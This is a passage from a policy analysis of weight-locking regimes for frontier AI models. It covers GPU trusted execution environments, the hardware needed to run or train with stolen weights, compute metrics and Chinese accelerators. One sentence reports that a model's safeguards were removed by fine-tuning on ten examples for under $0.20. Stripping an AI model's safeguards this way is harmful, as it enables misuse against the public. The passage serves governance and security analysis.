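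A state that owns the building can also attack the chips physically. RAND's 2024 report on weight security defines five levels, from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which should stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. It recommends SL4 or SL5 for frontier models. SL4 requires a trusted execution environment (TEE) that resists physical attack. GPUs did not yet have one, according to the report, which cited Nvidia's documentation for the H100. The report still called confidential computing a priority because the experts it consulted overwhelmingly agreed on its importance, but it warned that the GPU version might not be ready for production. Blackwell's encrypted links between GPUs make the connections harder to tap, but they don't protect against someone who opens the chip.

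Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, one of which relies on security features in chips. Some versions of these features are already common because they help with ordinary cybersecurity. Of the six layers, this one offers the fullest view of what a chip is doing, and it could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. But it also has "severe security challenges", and they want chip designers to replace today's features with openly published, heavily vetted ones. Researchers have already defeated attestation on commercial hardware, including by attacking SEV-SNP, the CPU protection that AMD's bridge depends on.

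A government that doesn't trust the country where a chip was designed also has to consider that the maker may have built in a hidden way to extract weights or forge attestations. Baker and colleagues suggest scanning a finished chip and checking its physical layout against the published design, but list this as an open research problem. Until someone solves it, a Chinese inspector who receives a valid attestation from an American GPU has to trust the manufacturer's account of what produced the signature.

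Ansari finds the same mismatch across hardware governance, where the mechanisms that treaties need most are the least mature. For a company guarding its model against competitors, an H100 with confidential computing switched on is a participating chip. But a treaty partner worried about the government hosting the chip would have good grounds to count it as an outside chip, along with everything else in the table. By that count, coverage today is close to zero.

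## What hardware does it take to run decrypted weights?

Someone with the unencrypted weights of a trillion-parameter model can run one copy on a single server with eight Nvidia A100s, a GPU released in 2020. Running ten thousand AI agents on that model at once takes hundreds or thousands of accelerators, and training a better model takes tens of thousands or more. How much a stock of outside chips matters therefore depends on how its owner wants to use it.

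To serve a single user, a machine mainly needs enough memory to hold the weights and enough memory bandwidth to read them quickly. Arithmetic speed, which the H100e measures, matters more when the machine has to process long documents, serve many users or train a model.

### Enough memory to hold the model

The memory needed is simple to calculate:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8 + room for context

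Developers can round a model's weights (also called parameters) to fewer bits, which saves memory but loses some accuracy. This is called quantisation. One trillion parameters need 2,000 GB of memory at 16 bits each, 1,000 GB at 8 bits and 500 GB at 4 bits. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses the 500 GB figure for Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter model whose developer has published the weights. Rounding probably can't shrink models much further. Common number formats in AI have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, with little or no room left, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026).

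The room for context holds intermediate results for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the conversation so far, so that the model doesn't have to process it again. Epoch AI estimates that these take up about 280 MB for an 8,000-token conversation with Kimi K2.6, or 35 KB per token. At that rate, a conversation of 128,000 tokens needs 4.5 GB, and one of a million tokens needs 35 GB. Kimi's design compresses these results, so other models may need considerably more. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report in *AgentX* that agents working through many steps with long contexts now dominate the traffic on commercial AI systems.

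The sizes of the leading closed models are not public, so large open-weight models are the best stand-ins. The table uses their sizes from *Agentic Inference Costs*, a page of benchmark results from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, and adds two hypothetical models with one and five trillion parameters. It lists the smallest number of chips that can hold each model's weights at 4 bits with at least a little room for context.

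| Model | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | A100s (80 GB) | RTX 5090 gaming cards (32 GB) | AMD MI355Xs (288 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 744 billion | 372 GB | 5 | 12 | 2 |
| Muse Spark Open | 816 billion | 408 GB | 6 | 13 | 2 |
| Invented example | 1 trillion | 500 GB | 7 | 16 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 800 GB | 11 | 26 | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 18 | 44 | 5 |
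| Invented example | 5 trillion | 2,500 GB | 32 | 79 | 9 |

A100 servers usually come with eight cards, so in practice a trillion-parameter model would occupy one server. The weights would leave 140 GB of the server's 640 GB of memory for context, enough for about 30 conversations of 128,000 tokens each on a model like Kimi K2.6.

Neither the A100 nor the AMD card has a TEE of its own, so both are outside the lock as things stand. The A100 is an older chip, but the AMD card is a current product with about as much memory as Nvidia's best, and two of them can hold a model that needs seven A100s.

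### Fast enough memory to use it

A model writes its answer one token at a time. For each token, the chip has to move the relevant weights from memory to its arithmetic units, where it does comparatively little with each one. A chip with a single user therefore spends most of its time waiting for memory, and its speed has a ceiling:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can read from memory each second. Morph's *A100 vs H100*, a vendor's guide, gives 2.04 TB/s for the A100 and 3.35 TB/s for the H100. The H100 does arithmetic about three times as fast as the A100 but reads memory only 1.64 times as fast, and bandwidth is the better guide to how much faster it generates text.

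The number of bytes read per token depends on the model's design. A dense model uses every weight for each token. Most of the largest open-weight models instead use a mixture of experts, in which the weights form many separate groups (the experts) and each token passes through only a few of them. The parameters a token passes through are called its active parameters. The machine reads only these for each token, but it must hold the whole model because the next token may need different experts.

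Suppose the trillion-parameter model is a mixture of experts with 32 billion active parameters. At 4 bits each, the machine reads 16 GB per token instead of 500 GB. An ordinary server processor that can read about 460 GB/s could then generate at most 460 ÷ 16, or about 29 tokens per second. On the same processor, a dense model with only 70 billion parameters would read 35 GB per token and generate at most 13 tokens per second. The mixture of experts could therefore run about twice as fast despite being fourteen times larger. This design suits machines with plenty of slow memory, including many computers not usually considered AI hardware.

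If active parameters grow in proportion to total parameters, a five-trillion-parameter model would have 160 billion active parameters, and each token would require reading 80 GB of weights.

| Hardware | Bandwidth | Needed for 1 trillion | Ceiling, tokens per second | Needed for 5 trillion | Ceiling, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server with eight A100s | 16.3 TB/s | 1 | 1,020 | 4 | 204 |
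| RTX 5090 gaming card | 1.8 TB/s | 16 | 112 | 79 | 22 |
| Desktop with 512 GB of shared memory | 0.82 TB/s | 1 | 51 | 5 | 10 |
| Server processor with enough memory | 0.46 TB/s | 1 | 29 | 1 | 6 |

The A100s have the highest ceiling because the eight cards in a server have fast links and can read their shares of the weights at the same time. The table assumes that separate servers, gaming cards and desktops, which lack such links, take turns, each running some of the model's layers and passing its result to the next. Adding machines makes room for a bigger model but doesn't make it faster for a single user. The desktop has the specifications of the largest version of Apple's 2025 Mac Studio.

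People read at roughly five tokens per second, so even the slowest speed in the table would keep up with a reader. That speed would be much less tolerable with a model that reasons at length before it answers. Ten thousand tokens of reasoning take almost six minutes at 29 tokens per second and almost half an hour at 6. Epoch AI assumes that commercial customers expect at least 35 tokens per second.

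Long inputs are a separate problem for slow machines. A chip can process all the tokens of an input in parallel, so its arithmetic speed sets the limit. Each active parameter takes about two operations per token. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), which introduces a benchmark built from real coding sessions, gives an average input of roughly 27,000 tokens per request. With 32 billion active parameters, such an input takes about 1.7 quadrillion operations. Eight A100s at peak speed would need 0.7 seconds. A server processor doing 20 trillion operations per second would need nearly a minute and a half before producing its first word, although it could reuse the results later in the same session.

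### How close real machines come

No machine reaches its theoretical maximum speed. Epoch AI fitted a model of inference to 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5 on Nvidia GPUs and found that the GPUs achieved about 30% of peak bandwidth, with an added delay of about 5 milliseconds per token. If the same figures held for older hardware, the trillion-parameter model would produce about 120 tokens per second on eight A100s, 29 on the gaming cards, 14 on the desktop and 8 on the server processor. The estimates for the desktop and the server processor may be too low, because the 30% figure is reduced by the time GPUs spend communicating with one another.

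Published measurements on A100s fit this picture reasonably well, though they involve smaller models. In the benchmark run *NVIDIA A100 80GB PCIe (2x)* (2025), two 80 GB A100s ran gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model distributed at about 4 bits per weight. The model uses roughly 5 billion of its 117 billion parameters for each token. The cards produced 97 tokens per second for a single request, compared with about 140 predicted from Epoch AI's fitted figures and about 1,500 if memory bandwidth were the only limit. Fixed delays take up most of the time because the cards read so little data for each token.

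A dense model came much closer to its limit. In *NVIDIA A100-PCIE-40GB (1x)* (2025), a single A100 with 40 GB of memory ran Mistral Nemo, which has 12 billion parameters, at 46.7 tokens per second. If the test used the developer's published 16-bit weights, the limit was about 64 tokens per second, so the card reached almost three-quarters of it.

GPUs are often quoted as running models 12 times faster than CPUs on average. The figure comes from *Evaluating the Performance of the DeepSeek Model in Confidential Computing Environment* (Dong and Wang, 2025), which measured how well models run inside TDX, the TEE on Intel's server processors. The tests used a machine with two 32-core Intel Xeon processors and three small versions of DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter R1 model, with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

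| Parameters | GPU, tokens per second | Processor alone | Processor in TDX | GPU ÷ processor alone | GPU ÷ TDX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 202.9 | 10.3 | 25.7 | 19.8 | 7.9 |
| 7 billion | 117.0 | 8.5 | 6.4 | 13.7 | 18.2 |
| 14 billion | 69.1 | 7.1 | 3.4 | 9.7 | 20.1 |

The last two columns are recalculated from the measured speeds and differ slightly from the paper. Dong and Wang list the ratios of GPU speed to TDX speed as 7.9, 18.2 and 9.7, which average 12. But 9.7 is the ratio for the processor without TDX, apparently entered in the wrong column. The correct figure is 20.1, which raises the average to 15. The average for the processor without TDX is 14.

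The correction doesn't change the order of magnitude, but there are stronger reasons not to base policy on this number. The paper doesn't name the GPU or give the precision of the weights. The smallest model ran more than twice as fast inside TDX as outside it, which security features are unlikely to explain and which suggests that the software settings differed. The GPU's advantage over the processor alone also shrank from 20 times to 10 as the models grew, so the results give no reason to expect a processor to fall further behind on a bigger model. All three models fit on one GPU, but a trillion-parameter model doesn't, so the relevant comparison is between one processor with a lot of memory and a whole server of GPUs.

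In similar tests on models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, *Distilled Large Language Model in Confidential Computing Environment for System-on-Chip Design* (2025) found GPUs more than 20 times as fast as CPUs, and 9 times as fast as CPUs in TDX. CPUs can still run large models, though slowly. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) ran a dense 70-billion-parameter model, Llama 2, entirely on Intel server CPUs, and the protected mode reduced throughput by less than 10%. It also found that CPUs could be more cost-effective than GPUs for some confidential workloads.

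### From one copy to a successor

A thief who wants to ask a stolen model a few questions needs far less hardware than a government that wants a workforce of agents. The table gives rough amounts for a model of one to two trillion parameters.

| Purpose | Hardware | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| One running copy | Eight A100s, or one server with over 500 GB of memory | Ordinary PCs and single gaming cards |
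| Fine-tuning | About ten A100s for days, up to about 200 to adjust every weight | Server processors and desktops |
| Ten thousand agents | Under 200 of Nvidia's GB300s, or about 7,000 H200s | Gaming cards; A100s become expensive |
| Training a successor | Tens to hundreds of thousands of current accelerators | A100s and, increasingly, H100s |

**One running copy.** An A100 counts as about a third of an H100, so eight come to less than 3 H100e. By the Epoch AI estimates used in the vendor comparison above, A100s make up only about 2% of the computing capacity sold since 2022, but that is still roughly a million cards. If they all have 80 GB, they could hold more than 100,000 copies of a trillion-parameter model. Nvidia's V100, from 2017, might also work, since 16 of the 32 GB version have enough memory. An ordinary PC has too little memory. It could read the weights from its disk, but a fast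 drive delivers about 14 GB/s, enough for less than one token per second.

A single copy of the model would be enough for someone who wants expert help with a weapon or a cyberattack, if the model can give it, but it would be of little use for replacing a research department.

**Fine-tuning** a model to remove its safeguards takes very little computation. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a 2024 experiment that did this with ten training examples for under $0.20, using OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Teaching a model a new skill takes more. A standard rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token, so training a model with 32 billion active parameters on a billion tokens would take about 2 × 10^20 operations. Eight A100s at 30% of peak speed would finish in three days, while a server processor doing 20 trillion operations per second would need more than three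 months.

Memory can be the bigger problem. A developer who adjusts every weight has to store several extra numbers for each one, commonly bringing the total to about 16 bytes per parameter. For a trillion parameters that is 16 TB, the memory of 200 A100s. Other methods leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of new ones, so they need only a little more memory than running the model.

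Thousands of agents don't need thousands of copies of the weights, because many conversations can share one running copy. Sharing also makes much better use of the hardware, since a chip that reads a set of weights from memory can use them for every user who needs them at that moment. In the A100 tests, the card running Mistral Nemo produced 47 tokens per second for one request and 3,542 in total for 256 requests at once, although each of those requests received only about 14.

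Newer machines perform far better but have the same trade-off between total output and speed per user. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes results for a rack of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, which produced 804 tokens per second in total for five simultaneous requests and almost 49,000 for 1,536. The speed per user fell from 161 to 32 tokens per second, and at the higher load the slowest tenth of requests waited more than nine seconds for the first word.

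A mixture of experts loses some of its advantage when many people use it at once. One token needs only a few experts, but a hundred users' tokens together need most of them, so the machine has to read nearly the whole model at each step. Eight A100s running the trillion-parameter model with all their memory in use would read almost 640 GB per step. That takes 39 milliseconds at peak bandwidth, which limits each user to about 25 tokens per second. With Epoch AI's fitted figures, the limit would be closer to 7. Nvidia's GB200 rack has nine times as many chips as the A100 server but reads memory 35 times as fast.

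The best measurements of serving capacity come from Artificial Analysis' benchmark, which replays coding sessions and counts how many agents a system can support at an acceptable speed. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that each GB300 supported 57.5 agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, while each H200 supported only 1.4. Ten thousand agents would need about 174 GB300s or 7,100 H200s. The accelerators alone would draw about 0.16 megawatts with GB300s and 3.8 megawatts with H200s. If the number of agents per chip fell in line with memory bandwidth from the H200 to the A100, the same job would take about 17,000 A100s.

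This comparison probably overstates the newer chip's advantage, because Nvidia tuned the GB300 system itself, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200s and warned that they might have more room for improvement. Still, better settings are unlikely to close a 41-fold gap. A large workforce of agents that could run on three racks of new accelerators can also run on old ones, but only in a facility big enough for its electricity supply to be noticeable.

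The amount of hardware needed depends almost as much on the length of the agents' tasks as on the chips. Epoch AI estimates that the world's Blackwell GPUs could have produced 20 billion tokens per second at the end of 2025 if each request had an 8,000-token input, but only 500 million with 128,000-token inputs. Agents on long assignments may therefore need 40 times as much hardware for each token they write.

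**Training a successor** takes far more hardware. Epoch AI estimates that frontier projects need tens to hundreds of thousands of chips. It also finds that leading chips drop out of frontier training a median of 3.9 years after release, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years across designs. By that measure, the A100 dropped out around 2024, and the H100, released in 2022, is reaching the same age now.

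Developers retire chips from frontier training because newer ones do more for the same money and electricity, but that may not matter to a government that can't get newer ones. European Union law presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Ten thousand retired A100s, working at 30% of their peak 16-bit speed, would reach that threshold in about four months. A training run ten times larger would take them more than three years, by which time developers with newer chips would probably be well ahead.

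Gaming cards are impractical for large-scale training mainly because they lack fast links. Chips must constantly exchange results during training, so thousands of cards connected by ordinary networks would spend much of their time idle until results from other cards arrived.

### Why H100-equivalents mismeasure inference

The H100e counts only arithmetic, so it measures training capacity fairly well but inference capacity badly. In November 2026, Epoch AI published an alternative, the Inference Performance Index, which also accounts for memory and communication between chips (Li 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). The index keeps the workload fixed and expresses each chip's capacity relative to a GB300's.

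By this measure, a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 for agents' work, according to Nexithon Technologies, although it performs only 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second. On those figures, the H100e understates the newer chip's advantage by a factor of ten. The Artificial Analysis results also suggest that the H100e understates it. A GB300 counts as 2.5 H100e, and an H200 counts as one because it has the same arithmetic speed as an H100. The GB300 therefore ran 23 agents per H100e in those tests, and the H200 ran 1.4.

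Capacity also depends heavily on how the chips are connected. GB300s, which come in racks of 72 with fast links between all of them, have about 1.9 times the capacity per GPU of B300s in groups of eight, though both use the same generation of silicon. A register that listed only the number and type of chips could be wrong about capacity by almost a factor of two.

Suppose a regime covers 100,000 GB300s, while 250,000 H100s belong to owners who refuse to join. Each group amounts to 250,000 H100e, so coverage is 50% by the usual measure. By the index of capacity for agents' work, the GB300s equal 2.5 million H100s, so coverage is 91%. If the H100s were covered and the GB300s were not, coverage would still be 50% by the usual measure but 9% by the index.

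So the error favours whichever side has the older chips, which is not necessarily the outside. AMD's MI355X, an outside chip, is already competitive with Nvidia's B200. In SemiAnalysis' test of long coding sessions, it served Kimi K3 at 39% lower cost than the B200 at the same speed per user, but DeepSeek V4 Pro at 48% higher cost.

The gap between the two measures is also growing. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li finds that the world's capacity to run agents grew by a factor of 4.6 that year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6. Older hardware is losing its share of the world's inference capacity faster than H100e figures indicate.

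For a single running copy, the H100e errs in the opposite direction by undervaluing old and slow machines. An A100 counts as a third of an H100, but both can have 80 GB of memory, and eight of either can hold the trillion-parameter model. A server processor counts for almost nothing but can also hold it. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that computing performance doubled every 2.3 years, while memory capacity and bandwidth took about 4 years to double. Old chips have therefore stayed useful for holding a model longer than their arithmetic speeds imply.

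Even leaving memory aside, counting operations can mislead. The Effective Altruism Forum post *the case for more fine grained tracking of compute for ai* points out that some accelerators use different basic operations from a GPU's, so the same number of operations per second can represent different amounts of useful work.

The new index doesn't give a permanent conversion rate either, because inference capacity also depends on software and the rest of the machine. Artificial Analysis saw the software settings for DeepSeek V4 Pro improve almost daily after the model's release. Nexithon Technologies describes a test by the storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius in which a server with eight B300s produced 3.7 times as many tokens per GPU-hour once it could keep old context on shared flash storage instead of recomputing it. WEKA sells such storage, so it had an interest in the result,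 but the chips were the same in both runs. An inspector who counted the chips correctly could still have been wrong by almost a factor of four about how many agents they could run.

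## Could Chinese-made accelerators run them, and would they join?

Chinese-made accelerators already run models with more than a trillion parameters, and at least one Chinese company has trained a model of that size on them. They are slower than Nvidia's chips and harder to program, and a memory shortage limits production at Huawei, by far the largest maker. Some Chinese accelerators have a trusted execution environment (TEE), so in principle they could take part in a weight lock. The main obstacle is trust, because the company that makes a chip also holds the keys used to authenticate it.

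### Running and training large models

The best-documented Chinese system is CloudMatrix384, in which Huawei connects 384 of its Ascend 910 accelerators and 192 server processors into one machine. Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, tested it with the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. Each accelerator could process 6,688 input tokens per second, or generate 1,943 output tokens per second while every user received at least 20 per second. Raising that minimum to 67 reduced each accelerator's output to 538 tokens per second.

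The Ascends beat published results for Nvidia's H100 and H800 per unit of theoretical arithmetic speed. This shows good software rather than a faster chip, since the paper's figures imply that each Ascend peaks at about 1,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, roughly three-quarters of an H100's peak.

The Ascend compares better on memory. According to Epoch AI, the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip in 2025, has 128 GB of memory and can read it at about 3.2 TB/s. An H100 reads slightly faster but has only 80 GB. Four 910Cs can hold a trillion 4-bit parameters.

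Commercial use has followed. In April 2026, DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model, optimised for Ascend chips. In a leaked transcript, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, tells investors that DeepSeek has about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, which he equates to about 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates that such a fleet could realistically process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens a day with V4 Pro, or 11 to 17 trillion if it mostly ran the smaller V4 Flash. DeepSeek's paying customers use roughly 3 to 10 trillion a day, so the fleet could plausibly meet that demand.

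Training on domestic chips is rarer. The clearest case is LongCat 2.0, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model that the delivery company Meituan trained on more than 50,000 domestic accelerators. Meituan didn't name the chip but said it had less memory than an H800, which has 80 GB. Cunningham infers that it was probably Huawei's older Ascend 910B, which has 64 GB, or something similar. He estimates that training took about 10^25 operations, which is the European Union's threshold, and that the final run would have taken about 33 days.

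Fifty thousand 910Bs amount to only about 17,000 H100e, so a country doesn't need a frontier-sized stock of chips to train a model of this kind. On third-party benchmarks, LongCat performs about as well as Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, well below the best models.

Other developers may have used Ascends for more training than they have disclosed. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds et al., 2026) examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Among the notable labs, only Zhipu AI's documentation mentioned training on Ascends, but more than 40% of the models gave no indication of the hardware used. DeepSeek reportedly used Ascends for part of V4's training. That could mean the expensive first stage, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens, or only the lighter work that follows.

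### What it costs to leave Nvidia's software

Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Huawei's counterpart, CANN, is much less mature. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software around Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips, when they can get them, for at least the next few years. DeepSeek, for example, tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia.

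Meituan succeeded partly by designing the model around the chips. It moved some work from arithmetic to memory, divided the training across the cluster in six ways, and arranged the machines in groups with fast internal links, which it says raised training speed by about 30%.

Moving a finished model is easier, because the new chips only have to run it. Zuo and colleagues converted DeepSeek-R1 to 8-bit integers because the Ascend 910C can't use the 8-bit format DeepSeek trains in. They also rewrote the basic operations for the 910C and spread the model across so many chips that each die held only one expert. On 16 benchmarks, the converted model was about as accurate as DeepSeek's own service.

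A thief with a stolen model of similar design could reuse much of this work, although an unusual architecture would take more effort. The model's answers might also get slightly worse, because different chips add numbers in different orders and so accumulate different rounding errors. Ríos and colleagues cite research in which accuracy varied by up to 9%, partly because of the hardware. That is a serious problem for a company selling a service but probably a minor one for an intelligence agency.

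How far behind the Ascends are depends on the job. Cunningham compares them with Nvidia's GB300:

| Job | Ascends needed to match one GB300 |
|---|---|
| Holding a model and reading it from memory | About 2 |
| Answering users | 3 to 5 |
| Training a frontier model | 8 to 10 |

He estimates that 50,000 of the new Ascend 950DT chips could train a model on the scale of Kimi K3 in about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146. The same number of GB300s could do it in around five days. The final training run may be a fifth or less of the computing a project needs, so the developer would need a large cluster for much of a year.

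These penalties make it harder to train a rival to the best American models, but they do much less to stop someone from running a leaked one. Electricity costs are not much of a deterrent either, since a 950DT uses about as much energy per generated token as a GB300.

### How many there are

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates Chinese makers' total sales at about 904,000 H100e, with a range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the total.

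| Maker | Chips sold | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei, Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 499,000 |
| Huawei, Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 201,800 |
| Alibaba (T-Head) | 470,000 | 70,500 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,600 |
| Baidu (Kunlunxin) | 200,000 | 25,800 |
| Five smaller makers | 195,000 | 36,700 |

The 910Cs alone have enough memory for well over 100,000 copies of a trillion-parameter model. The smaller makers' chips are less useful for training, because each family has its own software and number formats, and developers can't easily combine them into one cluster. These chips can still run separate copies of a model.

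China also has foreign chips, and estimates of its total computing power differ widely. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies had just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that about 10% of computing since 2022 ended up in China. ChinaTalk estimates 2.8 million H100 equivalents, about 14% of the world total it uses, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

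Most of the disagreement is about what to count. Adding up ChinaTalk's components one at a time nearly reproduces all three figures:

| What the total includes | H100e | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Huawei's chips | 1.16 million | 6% |
| Plus other Chinese makers | 1.37 million | 7% |
| Plus smuggled chips | 1.82 million | 9% |
| Plus chips rented abroad | 2.85 million | 14% |

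Epoch AI's 5% figure covers only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips bought by mainland customers, and excludes smuggling and foreign rentals. Its 10% figure comes from customs records, which can reveal some smuggled hardware. In 2024 and 2025, for example, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

The estimates for smuggled and rented chips are the least certain. ChinaTalk estimates that smuggled chips amount to 452,000 H100e, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. Epoch AI's median is higher, at 660,000, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. For rented capacity, ChinaTalk gives a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million.

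A weight-lock regime would have to deal with each group differently. The rented chips are in data centres outside China, many of them in Southeast Asia, so the governments there could require the owners to join regardless of what Beijing decides. Many of the smuggled chips are Nvidia models that have a TEE, but their owners are unlikely to register hardware they weren't allowed to buy. The chips made in China will be included only if China agrees.

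Counting chips in H100e also understates China's capacity to run trained models. Chinese customers legally bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20, a chip with slow arithmetic but fast memory. These count as only 224,000 H100e, but ChinaTalk argues that an H20 may run trained models better than an H100.

No single Chinese site has close to the capacity of the largest American ones. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia draws 170 megawatts and has 910Bs and 910Cs with a combined capacity of 81,000 H100e. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. But Horinger is growing quickly. It had 19,000 H100e in March 2026, and Epoch AI projects 141,000 for early 2028. It already has nearly five times the capacity that Meituan probably used to train LongCat.

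### Memory limits new production

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4% of the 23 million H100 equivalents it expects from Nvidia, and would still be only 6% at the high end of its range for Huawei and the low end for Nvidia.

The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before American export controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of that year's Ascends will use HBM made in China, while another 510,000 will depend on stockpiled or smuggled HBM.

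The remaining 750,000 are 950PRs, a new chip that doesn't use HBM. Its memory is half as fast as the 910C's, so it generates answers slowly, and Huawei intends it mainly for processing long inputs. It still has 128 GB of memory, so the HBM shortage limits how fast Chinese chips can run a model more than how many copies they can hold.

Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, it would produce just under 1 million H100e in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's output. By memory bandwidth, the same chips would equal 2.8 million H100s, or 3.2% of Nvidia's output. Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030 under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories.

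Exports could matter more than domestic production until then. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warns that selling China three million Nvidia H200s in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. Those chips, at least, have a trusted execution environment (TEE) and could join a weight-locking regime.

Huawei's small share of world production is less reassuring to an American government worried about a leaked model than to one worried about losing a race to train better models. A year's output of 880,000 H100e would nearly double the stock of Chinese-made chips, and someone with the plaintext weights could use any of those chips, regardless of how many Nvidia makes.

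### Chinese TEEs and their keys

According to Huawei (2025), its Ascend accelerators have a trusted execution environment (TEE) that keeps a model's weights away from malicious users and administrators during training, fine-tuning and inference. It works with a second TEE in Huawei's Kunpeng server processors, and each has its own hardware root of trust. Huawei lists protection across a whole cluster as future work.

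The features customers can use appear to be narrower. Huawei's *Feature Updates* for its Kunpeng confidential-computing software list support for inference on a single Ascend card in a protected container. A card with 128 GB can hold about 250 billion parameters at 4 bits, so a trillion-parameter model needs several cards and this feature can't protect it. Huawei says its newer Kunpeng 950 processor can attest to its own state and bring attached devices into a protected virtual machine. On paper, Ascends offer more protection than AMD's GPUs or Google's TPUs, but less than Nvidia's Blackwell for models that need many chips.

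Hygon said in April 2026 that both its server processors and its accelerators support confidential computing, according to GMT8 Press' *HaiGuang Information releases the annual version of DCU software stack* (2026). Its published code supports at least part of this claim, since *csv_rs/api/dcu/mod.rs* contains the steps for checking an attestation report from one of its accelerators. The software first confirms that the report is fresh, then follows a chain of signatures from the Hygon Root Key to a signing key, to a key for the individual chip, and finally to the report. It is unclear whether Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu and the smaller makers offer anything comparable.

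Whoever controls the key at the top of the chain can vouch for any chip. Hygon controls that key for its own accelerators. Huawei probably does for its Ascends, judging by a research prototype from its Zurich laboratory. In that prototype, described in *ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024), the vendor fuses a root key into the chip and signs its firmware.

Chinese engineers have tried to reduce this dependence on the manufacturer. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF, 2025) describes a system already in use that combines a Hygon processor's attestation with one from a separate, inexpensive security chip. Customers can choose who certifies the security chip, including an independent authority. This gives them a second check on the server, but Hygon still vouches for its own accelerators.

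*一种对异构计算设备进行安全认证、密钥交换的方法及装置* (侯, 闫 and colleagues, 2025), a patent application from the Southern University of Science and Technology and an affiliate of the Chinese company Ant Group, describes a device much like a flexHEG. It seals an accelerator in a case with a security chip, an encryption engine and a sensor that detects opening. The security chip records every opening and includes the record in its signed reports, so a server can reject a device that someone has opened. The accelerator needs no TEE of its own, and the owner can replace it with another type, so the method could suit many existing Chinese chips.

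The design is weaker than a flexHEG in that it records tampering for the next check but doesn't erase any secrets. Data travels unencrypted between the accelerator and the encryption engine inside the case, so someone who opened it while a model was running might copy the weights before any server detected the tampering.

### Why each side would hesitate

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and remote shut-off features in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had such features. A weight lock would openly include a similar feature.

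Chinese developers also have less to protect than American ones. Many publish their weights, and a lock can't protect weights that anyone can download. They are also short of computing power, so losing capacity to security checks hurts them more than it would hurt a company with plenty of chips.

A reciprocal agreement might still appeal to Beijing. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 is in the United States, so a rule binding both countries' chips would cover about seven times as much American capacity as Chinese. But its appeal depends on China being able to check that American chips comply, and an assurance signed by Nvidia wouldn't be enough.

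The US government has the same problem in reverse. Huawei or Hygon could sign an attestation for a machine with no protections, perhaps on the Chinese government's orders, and an American key service would accept the signature as valid. American developers can avoid this risk by leaving Chinese chips off the approved list, which is the sensible choice for secrecy.

Excluding Chinese-made accelerators does nothing about leaked weights, however. Including them would help only if they also blocked models that the regime hadn't approved, a much larger concession than adopting a security feature that Huawei already promotes to its customers.

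### Would a jointly designed lock help?

Aarne and Petrie expect that some governments will reject any existing commercial design, even after a detailed review, for fear of a hidden flaw. They point to speculation that America's National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. Their report offers several ways around this:

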